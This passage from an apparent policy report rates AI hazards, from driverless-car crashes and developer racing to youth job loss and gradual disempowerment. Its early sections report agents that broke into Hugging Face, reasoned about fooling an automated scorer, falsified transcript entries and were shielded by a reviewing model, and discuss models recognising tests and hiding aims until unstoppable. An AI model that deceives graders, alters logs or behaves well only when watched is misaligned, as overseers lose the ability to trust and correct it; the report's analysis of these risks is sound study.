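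The customers in this example would notice the missing money, but many harms of this kind would be harder to notice, such as slightly worse advice or safety research that leads nowhere, so visibility gets a 2. Attributability also gets a 2. The bank's records might show which model wrote the faulty line, but the line would look the same whether it was sabotage or a mistake, so nobody would think to look for an aim without some other reason for suspicion.

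Misalignment scores 1 for measurability. Developers mainly look for hidden aims by putting a model in situations where it could misbehave and watching what it does. This works less well if the model recognises the test. In one OpenAI training run, the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, according to results from September 2025.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share b of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share q of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in a share

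b × (1 − q)

of them. With b at 1%, they would see 0.98% when q is 2%, and 0.79% when q is 20.6%. An underestimate of a fifth is tolerable. But if q reached 99%, they would see only 0.01%, and a thousand tests would have about a 90% chance of showing no misbehaviour at all. The figure of 20.6% is therefore not alarming by itself, and recognising a test does not prove that a model will behave differently in it. The rise is the worrying part, together with the fact that a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Testers who do not know q can't correct for it.

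Reading a model's written reasoning is the other main way to look for hidden aims. Nearly everything METR and OpenAI learned about the agents' motives came from this reasoning. The agents openly discussed how to fool the scorer, apparently without expecting it to read their reasoning. METR suspects this openness is related to OpenAI's effort not to train its models on the content of their reasoning. But reasoning became harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI designated "Critical" in September 2026. If such a model carried out a similar attack, investigators might be able to establish what the agents did but learn much less about why.

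Records of actions can be unreliable too. The agents developed a way to make a transcript show one action while they took another, and METR found altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. All the alterations it found were small, obvious trials, but METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, so the two organisations may be describing different logs.

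Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), so METR delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents built on the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. METR found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code with a harmless-sounding description, and the reviewing model failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewing model then suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR did not catch the model lying, but it is not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

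Capability is usually easier to measure than intention, but it too becomes uncertain when a model cheats. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how cheating is scored. A government that wanted to know how much damage a model with a hidden aim could do would have to start from an estimate this uncertain, and it would still not know what the aim was.

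### Would small failures come first?

People disagree about whether a dangerous hidden aim would give any warning. On the more hopeful view, models gradually learn to conceal things, as they learn everything else, so developers will see many clumsy attempts at deception before a skilled one. Each failed attempt would show developers what to fix while the damage was still small.

The Hugging Face attack supports this view. The agents overloaded the service they depended on, wrote out their plans in their reasoning and attracted the victim's attention within days. They also aimed to erase evidence from earlier in their transcripts, but METR saw no sign that they had managed it by 13 July. These models could break into a well-defended company before they could reliably hide what they had done. If the two abilities keep developing in that order, there will be more warnings.

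On the other view, a capable system would give few signs of misalignment, because it would have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. The same attack offers some support for this view too, because the agents adapted their deception to the check they expected. They thought the scorer would read their actions, so they tried to falsify those and did not disguise their reasoning. METR saw them try to fool only the automated scorer, never people, but the scorer alone decided whether they passed. A model that expected people to read its reasoning might disguise that as well.

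Correcting the failures that developers find could make the problem worse. If a developer trains a model until monitors no longer catch it cheating, the training may have removed the tendency to cheat or only the kinds of cheating that the monitors can detect, and the results would look the same at first in either case.

The disagreement is about whether models will be able to hide an aim reliably before or after they can do irreversible harm. The incidents of 2026 favour the hopeful view, but its opponents would also have predicted clumsy failures from that year's models if they were not yet good at hiding. The two views differ about later models. A drop in reported incidents would fit both, since it could mean that developers had trained their models better or secured their test environments, or that the models had become harder to catch. Warning time gets a 2 because signs may well come,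 but a reasonable official could read them either way and could not count on a second chance.

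## Structural risks: racing, job loss and gradual disempowerment

Investigators could trace the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's agents because one company ran them and kept the records. Structural harm is harder to trace because it comes from many people responding to the same incentives. If ten thousand employers each hire one fewer graduate, none of them has done anything unusual or has a record of the whole pattern.

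The table rates three structural hazards. Racing between developers is the easiest to see, followed by job loss among young workers, although job loss is easier to measure. Gradual disempowerment is the hardest to see. It is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state.

| Hazard | Visibility | Attributability | Measurability | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
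| Racing between developers | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Job loss among young workers | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

### Why careful developers race

AI developers compete in public, announcing each new model and publishing its test scores next to those of competing models. The harm comes from the safety work they skip to be first.

A simple example shows the incentive. Suppose developers A and B finish their models on the same day, and each can release its model now or spend three months testing it. The market is worth 100 in profit. If they release at the same time, each gets 50. If one releases first, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. An untested model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a tested one has a 1% chance. A disaster costs each developer 100, whichever model caused it, because customers and regulators turn against the whole industry.

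If both test, each can expect 50 − (0.01 + 0.01) × 100 = 48. If A releases now while B tests, A can expect 80 − (0.10 + 0.01) × 100 = 69 and B can expect only 9. If both release now, each can expect 50 − (0.10 + 0.10) × 100 = 30.

| | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A 48, B 48 | A 9, B 69 |
| A releases now | A 69, B 9 | A 30, B 30 |

A does better by releasing now whether B tests (69 instead of 48) or not (30 instead of 9). B is in the same position, so both release now and get 30 each, although they would have got 48 each if both had tested. Everyone else does worse too, because the expected number of disasters rises from 0.02 to 0.20. Neither developer is malicious, and both would prefer everyone testing to this outcome.

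The result depends on how much being first is worth. With these numbers, a developer gains by releasing early only if the first to release gets more than 59 of the 100. If customers switched easily between models, a developer would lose little by waiting three months, and both would test. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore suggest asking whether a technology makes competition appear more winner-take-all. The appearance matters because developers act on how they expect the market to behave.

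A penalty of more than 21 for releasing an untested model would make testing the better choice for both developers, and both would gain. Legal liability could have the same effect. If a disaster did 1,000 of damage to the public and the developer responsible had to pay for it, the extra nine percentage points of risk would cost that developer 90 on average. But a court would have to trace the disaster to the right model, and the developer would need enough money to pay.

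In this example, if one developer tests, the risk falls by nearly half, from 0.20 to 0.11, because there are only two developers. If there were ten, one developer's testing would reduce the risk by 9%, and that developer would lose customers to the other nine.

Competition between states may work differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, on weapons that choose their own targets. He thought the United States would build them only if its adversaries did and the weapons' "machine speed" put it at a disadvantage. A developer in the example gains by releasing even if its competitor waits, whereas Work describes a country that would rather hold back as long as others do. If every country felt that way, inspections might be enough to reassure them that the others were holding back. An outsider can't easily tell which kind of race is under way, because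 in both kinds the participants blame each other.

Visibility gets a 4 because everyone can see the race, though usually only insiders know which tests a company cut short. Attributability gets a 2. After the Uber crash, the car's recordings could not show what its engineers would have done without competitors. Even in the example, where the probabilities are known, one in ten of the disasters that untested models cause would have happened after testing too, so nobody could be certain that the race had caused a particular one.

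Measurability also gets a 2. Outsiders can count the months between releases, and the weeks of testing if a developer publishes them. To estimate the risk from those figures, they would need to know how much testing improves a model's safety. The example assumes 10% and 1%, and experts could disagree about both.

Governments have had years of warning. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described competitive pressure on safety in 2019, which they called "a time of relative calm". But an official can see a fast release schedule as healthy competition, and the response is slow. Within a country, a legislature can impose the same rule on every developer, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the main obstacle in practice is that regulators lack resources and expertise. No authority can do this across countries, so governments would have to agree on what the problem is and where to set limits, then find ways to monitor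 one another and punish violations. They did this with the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Warning time gets a 3.

### A 19% gap in jobs for young workers

Governments publish employment figures every month, so they should notice quickly if jobs disappear. It is much harder to establish why.

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing young people's employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for US employers. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. It divides occupations into five groups by how much of their work a large language model could take over, then compares employment by age.

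Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations therefore stood at

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

of the level it would have reached if it had kept pace, which is a gap of 19%. On the same measure the gap was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and 16%, but those figures came from a different calculation, so comparing them with the 19% would exaggerate the increase.

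Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job loss. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations.

The 19% gap in young workers' employment between exposed and other occupations can arise without anyone losing a job. Suppose two occupations employ 100 young people each, and ten who would have entered the exposed one choose the other instead. The exposed occupation then employs 90 and the other 110, a gap of 18% with nobody out of work. The real figures partly resemble this, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%. Young workers did fall behind, though, because employment grew in every older age group.

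The gap also came mainly from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose those jobs more often than before. Someone who loses a job can tell a reporter or a union, but a rejected applicant usually can't know whether the employer has given the work to an AI system. Visibility gets a 3 because the people affected notice that work is hard to find, and specialists with payroll data can see the pattern.

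Several findings suggest that AI is the cause. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use the Claude models to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use them to assist with their work. The gap also remains after Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computer occupations, and after they adjust for exposure to higher interest rates.

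Other findings weaken the case. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed group of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for how many people in each occupation have degrees cuts this to about 9 points. The payroll data fit two explanations. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it was meant to isolate.

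The gap is also much smaller in a national survey by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2.2 percentage points in the survey, which is within the margin of error, and 13.2 points in the payroll data. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services and differ most for education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early, descriptive indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

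### Is remote work the real cause?

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) attributes much of the decline in junior hiring to remote work. It draws on data from 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In each country, the junior share of new hires has fallen 8 to 11 percentage points since 2019, according to Fortune (2026).

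The jobs that AI can do are largely the jobs that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler ranked occupations by how well suited they are to AI and to remote work, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order. Software developers are near the top of both lists and electricians near the bottom. Researchers who look only at AI could therefore mistake the effects of remote work for those of AI. Remote work could plausibly hurt beginners, since they are harder to supervise from a distance and learn less from colleagues they rarely meet.

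Lambert and Schindler found that the junior share of new hires fell by around 5 percentage points more by 2025 in occupations with much higher exposure to either AI or remote work. When they considered both at once, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero.

The timing also favours remote work. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, by the economist David Deming, points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT. AI can't have started that decline, though it could have prolonged it. Deming also suggests that remote work made junior jobs easier to hand to AI by separating them into routine tasks that a machine could read.

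Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work and found that the gap between the most and least exposed occupations fell only from about 18 to 15 points. They also found a gap among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They then followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. The disagreement may therefore come from the data. Lambert and Schindler relied on online professional profiles and judged seniority by the job, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues judged it by age.

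A stronger test would compare similar firms that began to use AI at different times for reasons unrelated to hiring. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, did this with GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. They studied 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code on GitHub and reviewed their contracts on regular dates. Each firm's schedule predated Copilot, and firms found it easier to buy Copilot during a review. A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than a firm still waiting for its review.

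Among firms that adopted Copilot because of the timing of their review, technical hiring fell by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. The firms did not lay off more people. Remote work is unlikely to explain the drop in hiring, because there is no obvious reason it would have affected firms with early reviews more than firms with late ones.

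This is better evidence of cause than either of the larger studies, but it covers only programming jobs at large firms, and we can't tell from it whether the programmers these firms did not hire found work elsewhere. Dillon also works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, although it is unclear which result would have suited the company. Even in this group, AI was not the only cause of the fall in hiring. At firms that never adopted Copilot, monthly hiring fell from 2.7% of the workforce to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that wider economic conditions account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022.

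Raymond and Dillon's study may also explain a finding that seems to contradict it. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 US firms by the financial company Ramp and the workforce research company Revelio Labs. At the firms that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level employees grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. But Raymond and Dillon found that early adopters were already hiring more people before Copilot came out. The growth could therefore be due to the kind of firm that buys AI rather than to AI itself.

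Graduate unemployment is less alarming than the payroll data. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put it at 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees. It treats this as evidence against AI being the main cause, because young people without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. Employ America, a research group, adds that graduates had been losing ground to other workers for years, and that only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023.

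These are good reasons not to blame AI for the weak job market as a whole. They are weaker evidence against an effect on particular jobs, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café is not counted as unemployed. The New York Fed counts such graduates as underemployed, and 42% of recent graduates were underemployed in the same quarter.

Measurability gets a 3 because the employment counts are good but estimates of AI's share of the decline range from almost nothing to most of it. Attributability gets a 2. Raymond and Dillon linked Copilot to fewer hires across thousands of firms, but their results can't be used to show that a particular person lost or missed out on a job because of it. Employers are also free to hire fewer people, so nobody is accountable for the overall drop in hiring.

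Warning time gets a 3 because the signs came early and remain ambiguous. The right response depends on the cause. Lambert and Schindler expect better management of junior staff to help if remote work is mainly responsible, whereas AI would require more drastic policies. Waiting also does harm, because firms that hire few beginners now will have fewer experienced workers to choose from in ten years.

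### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Job loss is one part of that argument.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these institutions partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the institutions need them. A company needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea needs people to pass it on. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60% for over a century. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society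 without it.

The next step in the argument is that AI reduces the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into other work, but AI may eventually compete with humans at almost all mental work. Strikes would then lose their force. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government that had automated its security forces would no longer depend on their consent.

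Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. Oil does not always have this effect, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs their work, so its example does not show what would happen in a state that needed neither their taxes nor their work.

AI could also make existing bad incentives worse. A company that profits from content people find hard to stop watching could use AI to find such content faster than human editors can. The spread of harmful ideas has so far been limited because a community that destroys itself can no longer pass them on. AI systems that pass ideas on to one another would remove that limit.

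Losses in one area then weaken the others. Suppose wages fall and voters persuade the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem, but people who used to fund the state now depend on it, and the companies that replaced them as its funders have gained influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. Companies already use economic power to gain influence. For example, the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both laws and public attitudes.

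At the end of this process, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens. In the milder version they live comfortably but decide very little. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues call this an existential catastrophe because it would be permanent and could end in extinction.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people who are less needed will be less well served. Retired people do little paid work, yet many governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that governments respect votes partly because they need the cooperation of the public as a whole, which no state has yet been able to do without. Neither side can cite a real case. The evidence on jobs also falls far short of showing general replacement, since experienced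 workers show no comparable gap and employment is flat or rising where AI assists workers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. This is a fair objection. The argument made by Kulveit and colleagues does not require a sudden leap in capabilities, but it does require AI to keep improving until it outcompetes people almost everywhere. A war, a financial crash or a ban on further development could stop that improvement partway. The critics would still need some reason to expect an interruption before people had lost much of their influence.

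### Would people notice and stop it?

Voters could elect someone to stop gradual disempowerment, but they would first have to agree on its cause. Many already suspect that something is wrong, as the graduates in NPR's report do. Yet even economists with millions of payroll records disagree about whether AI or remote work explains the decline in junior hiring. Voters would have to judge a slower process across the economy, culture and the state, perhaps while average incomes were rising. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies would use their growing wealth to influence opinion and policy, and that a country that gave up AI's benefits could fall behind those that did not.

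This reply suggests that an election could come too late, or give the winner a mandate for the wrong remedy. It does not show that voters would fail. Democracies have regulated powerful industries before, and even tobacco companies eventually lost much of their influence.

Another objection is that AI systems that truly served their users would warn them. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, and they propose AI delegates to represent people's interests in negotiations too fast or complex for humans. But they deny that aligning each system with its user is enough. In the race example, an honest adviser to developer A would tell it to release now, since that is the better choice whatever B does. B's adviser would say the same, and both developers would end up with the worse result. The advisers could do better if they were able to negotiate a binding agreement. The objection is therefore much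 stronger if AI makes agreements easier to reach and enforce than if it only makes people better informed.

People might also keep control because they own the AI companies or govern the countries where those companies operate. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who argues that ownership does not protect power when technology changes fast. England's landed aristocrats were rich and powerful when the Industrial Revolution began, but they lost much of their power to entrepreneurs. This example shows that owners can lose power to other people, but not that they can lose it to AI. An owner could still delegate decisions to AI to keep up with competitors, and in time might understand too little of the business to overrule it.

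If a few owners or officials did keep control, most people would still lose it. Governments might find that kind of disempowerment easier to see, because the people who benefited could be identified, but they would be less likely to act on it if they were among those people.

### No event, no culprit and no unit

Visibility gets a 2. Chin notes that a gradual loss of control has no single agent or defining event. A bank that lets an AI system approve loans and a minister who lets one draft a bill are both doing something ordinary, and each change might be an improvement. The score is 2 rather than 1 because some researchers are already looking for the pattern.

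Attributability does get a 1. No particular system causes the harm, and no single person or company could stop it by acting differently. A firm that kept all its human staff might go bankrupt, and its competitors would carry on as before.

There is no agreed unit for human influence either, though people have still published probabilities. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. This figure didn't come from a tested model, so measurability gets a 1.

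Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators that could improve on this. The last column of the table gives what each could miss.

| Proposed indicator | What it would track | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | How much of all income people earn by working | People who keep their pay but follow an AI system's instructions |
| AI's share of national output | How much of the economy runs on AI | Who decides what the AI produces |
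| Share of major company decisions made by AI | How much managers delegate | Managers who approve every recommendation without checking it |
| Share of popular content made by people | AI's role in culture | Human authors who write whatever an algorithm will promote |
| Complexity of laws | Whether citizens can follow the law | Simple laws that no human thought through |
| Chatbots' influence on their users | How far individuals defer to AI | Influence through employers, markets and governments |

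Labour's share of income is the most practical of these, because statisticians already calculate it, but its meaning is ambiguous. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 300 while labour's share falls from 60% to 30%. Workers' total income rises by 50%, from 60 to 90, even though their share has halved. A government could emphasise either figure. The share could also stay at 60% while people lost their influence, if officials and managers kept their salaries but stopped making real decisions.

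Chatbot conversations would give more direct evidence. A developer could sample them and count how often people ask a model to make a personal decision for them. But the developer would rarely see whether people followed the advice, or whether it was good. Someone who accepts sound medical advice has not lost influence worth keeping. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence as an open research question. Developers also hold the conversations, so a government would depend on them for the results.

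Tracking an indicator for years might not help identify the point of no return. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for years as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete, so someone watching wages would be reassured for most of that period.

The margin M = W − R can't be calculated for this hazard, because nobody knows what would mark the point of no return. It might come when a government could no longer switch off the systems that run its tax office, or when voters no longer had the economic power to make it try. R is likely to be long. Kulveit and colleagues think that an effective response would need international coordination and that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan. Warning time gets a 2. The process would probably take years and produce many signs, but each could have a harmless explanation, and people might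 recognise the last chance to act only after it had passed.

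## The ratings side by side

A driverless-car crash has or shares the highest score on all four properties, and gradual disempowerment has or shares the lowest. Any sensible way of combining the scores will therefore rank no hazard above the crash or below gradual disempowerment, but the order of the eight hazards in between depends partly on the method.

| Hazard | Source | Visibility | Attributability | Measurability | Warning time | Reason for the lowest score |
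|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless-car crash | Accident | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Slow criminal case, no official mileage, software shared across a fleet |
| Deepfake fraud | Misuse | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Thieves abroad, many losses unreported |
| Unauthorised actions by an AI agent | Misalignment | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Only developers know the number of runs |
| Wrong automated decision on benefits | Accident | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Each error reaches one person by post |
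| Racing between developers | Structural risk | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Nobody knows what a developer would have done without rivals, or how much risk testing removes |
| Job loss among young workers | Structural risk | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Nobody can trace one missing job to AI |
| AI-enabled cyberattack | Misuse | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Attackers hide, and victims can't see AI's part |
| AI-assisted biological weapons | Misuse | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | No cases, and no agreed estimate of how many people would try |
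| Deployed model with hidden aims | Misalignment | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Models may recognise the test |
| Gradual disempowerment | Structural risk | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No culprit and no agreed unit |

Measurability scores lowest, or ties for lowest, for eight of the ten hazards. The exceptions are wrong benefit decisions, which outsiders seldom notice, and job loss. Across all ten hazards, the average is 3.2 for visibility, 2.9 for warning time, 2.5 for attributability and 2.2 for measurability, so governments are more likely to know that a problem exists than how large it is.

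### The mean and the minimum

Two obvious ways to combine four scores into one are to take their mean or to take the lowest.

| Hazard | Mean | Rank by mean | Minimum | Rank by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless-car crash | 4.25 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Deepfake fraud | 3.50 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Unauthorised actions by an AI agent | 3.00 | 3 | 2 | 3–7 |
| Wrong automated decision on benefits | 2.75 | 4–6 | 2 | 3–7 |
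| Racing between developers | 2.75 | 4–6 | 2 | 3–7 |
| Job loss among young workers | 2.75 | 4–6 | 2 | 3–7 |
| AI-enabled cyberattack | 2.50 | 7 | 2 | 3–7 |
| AI-assisted biological weapons | 2.25 | 8 | 1 | 8–10 |
| Deployed model with hidden aims | 1.75 | 9 | 1 | 8–10 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 1.50 | 10 | 1 | 8–10 |

Ranking hazards by their minimum score instead of their mean moves unauthorised agent actions from third to fifth and cyberattacks from seventh to fifth, if tied hazards are given the middle of the ranks they cover. These are the largest moves in rank. Biological weapons have the largest drop in score, from 2.25 to 1, because the attention that an outbreak would attract raises their mean but not their minimum. Using the minimum changes the order only by creating ties, so no two hazards swap places.

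Taking the mean assumes that a strength makes up for a weakness, and that a point is worth the same on every property. The scale does not support the second assumption, since its numbers only rank hazards. The first is also doubtful for biological weapons, because noticing an outbreak quickly would not tell a government how likely the next one was or how much to spend on preventing it.

Taking the minimum assumes that a government needs all four properties to act. This suits some policies. A court can't make a developer pay for a harm unless someone notices it, traces it and puts a sum on it. Other policies require fewer properties. A government could pay to train young people who can't find work without naming a culprit, and the lowest of job loss's other three scores is 3. A better rule would take the minimum over only the properties a policy requires, but it would give a different ranking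 for each policy.

### How much does the source explain?

| Source | Hazards rated | Average of the means | Range of the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 2 | 3.50 | 2.75–4.25 |
| Misuse | 3 | 2.75 | 2.25–3.50 |
| Misalignment | 2 | 2.38 | 1.75–3.00 |
| Structural risk | 3 | 2.33 | 1.50–2.75 |

In every source, the most and least legible hazards are at least 1.25 points apart, which is more than the 1.17 points between the highest and lowest source averages.

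Statisticians would divide the variation among the ten means into a part between sources and a part within them. The squared distances from the overall mean of 2.70 add up to 5.73, and differences between sources account for 1.90 of that, or 33%. That sounds like a fair amount until one asks what chance would produce. If someone sorted ten hazards at random into four groups, differences between the groups would on average account for

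(4 − 1) / (10 − 1) ≈ 33%

of the variation. Knowing the source of these ten hazards therefore helps no more than a random label would.

The result is weaker evidence about AI risks in general, because the hazards were not a random sample. The three kinds of misuse were chosen to cover a wide range, as were the two kinds of accident, which inflates the spread within sources. The ten hazards show that large exceptions exist, but not how common they are.

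"Misuse, accident, misalignment, structural" is therefore a poor order of legibility. Accidents rate higher than misuse only because of driverless cars; without them, both would score 2.75. Misalignment and structural risk are nearly level. Misuse and accidents do average higher than the other two, but unauthorised agent actions, racing and job loss all have higher means than two of the three kinds of misuse.

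The top three hazards (car crashes, deepfake fraud and intrusions by agents) also all happen as separate events that somebody can recognise as wrong, and often enough for people to learn from them. Frequency alone isn't enough, because benefit errors are frequent too, but each looks like an ordinary decision. This pattern comes from looking at the scores afterwards, so testing it would require a new set of hazards.

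### What the incident databases hold

Collections of AI incidents provide a rough outside check on the visibility scores. The AI Incident Database is the best-known collection compiled by hand. Members of the public and specialists submit reports, mostly from the news, and editors give all reports of one event a single number. The numbers had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, automates the same task. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then screen about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keep 10 to 30. They label an event an "incident" if AI led to harm and a "hazard" if it plausibly could. By early December the OECD had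 about 19,565 incidents and hazards.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker takes 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database and has a language model sort them by type, so it isn't a third source. The tracker is useful because its categories include slow and structural harms. The AI Incident Database publishes an automatic classification of 988 incidents under the same categories. The last three counts in the table are what remains after subtracting the larger categories.

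| Type of risk | Incidents, out of 988 | Rated hazards of this type, with visibility scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 253 | Driverless-car crash (5), wrong decision on benefits (2) |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 193 | Deepfake fraud (4) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | At most 6 | AI-enabled cyberattack (3), biological weapons (4) |
| AI pursuing its own goals, and other system-safety problems | At most 8 | Unauthorised agent actions (3), hidden aims (2) |
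| Human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harms | At most 40 | Racing (4), job loss (3), gradual disempowerment (2) |

The incident counts fit the high score for fraud and the low scores for hidden aims and gradual disempowerment. We can't use them to check the score of 4 for biological weapons, because it describes an attack that has not happened. The clearest mismatch between score and count is for racing. The scheme has a category for competition between developers, but that category and seven others together contain at most 40 incidents.

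A count is an imperfect check because it also depends on how often the harm occurs. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count mixes together. In symbols,

N = E × h × r,

where N is the number of recorded incidents, E is how much people use a system, h is how often each use does harm, and r is the share of harms that someone records. If a million people use a tool, it harms one in 1,000 of them and the press reports one harm in 100, then N is 10. Twice as many users would raise N to 20. So would twice the press attention, or a tool twice as dangerous.

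Only r is close to visibility, and it is low even for fraud. The FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints for 2025, about twelve times the total number of entries in the AI Incident Database across all years and types of incident. The comparison is loose because one entry can cover many victims, such as the entry on a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people.

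Editors' interests also affect r. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counts 27 on scams, 18 on robots and vehicles, 11 on agents and cybersecurity and five on economic harms. Atherton, one of the database's editors, warns against reading such groups as frequencies. The batch contains a cluster from Kosovo because he noticed reports of faked election videos there and searched back through the local press.

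Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that more than a third of the incidents in the databases since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Atherton told Booth that when a scam spreads on Facebook, the coverage names Meta but not the tool that made the fake. That fits the attributability rating of 3 for deepfake fraud, and might even justify a 2.

### Harms without an event

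A news database can have a category for a slow harm and still contain no cases of it, because a report must describe an event to be included. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is unusually clear about this requirement. Its software accepts a news report as an incident only if the report names someone involved, a type of incident, an AI system, and a time or place. It sets aside other reports about AI risk as "discussion-level". The software needs these details to tell whether two articles describe the same event.

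An article on the decline in junior hiring would probably fail this test because it would have no particular employer or AI system to name.

Job loss does appear in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* when it makes the news. Three of the 17 latest entries in a November copy are about jobs: Qantas's plan to cut 850 corporate posts, a German official's forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and a survey of workers whose employers replaced them with AI and later asked them back. The forecast counts as one hazard, and Claude's deletion of a professor's lecture notes, which the professor later recovered, counts as one incident.

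Incident counts can also jump when a company releases its own figures. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The 2024 entries covered two such conversations, and the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025. Chatbots are very unlikely to have become thousands of times more dangerous in a year. Some of the 2025 entries covered many cases at once, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

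Incident counts can miss structural causes even when an event does occur. The MIT tracker's language model must assign each incident a single type of risk. If it files a crash like Uber's under lack of capability, the count omits any competitive pressure behind the crash. A low count for racing is therefore weak evidence that racing does little harm.

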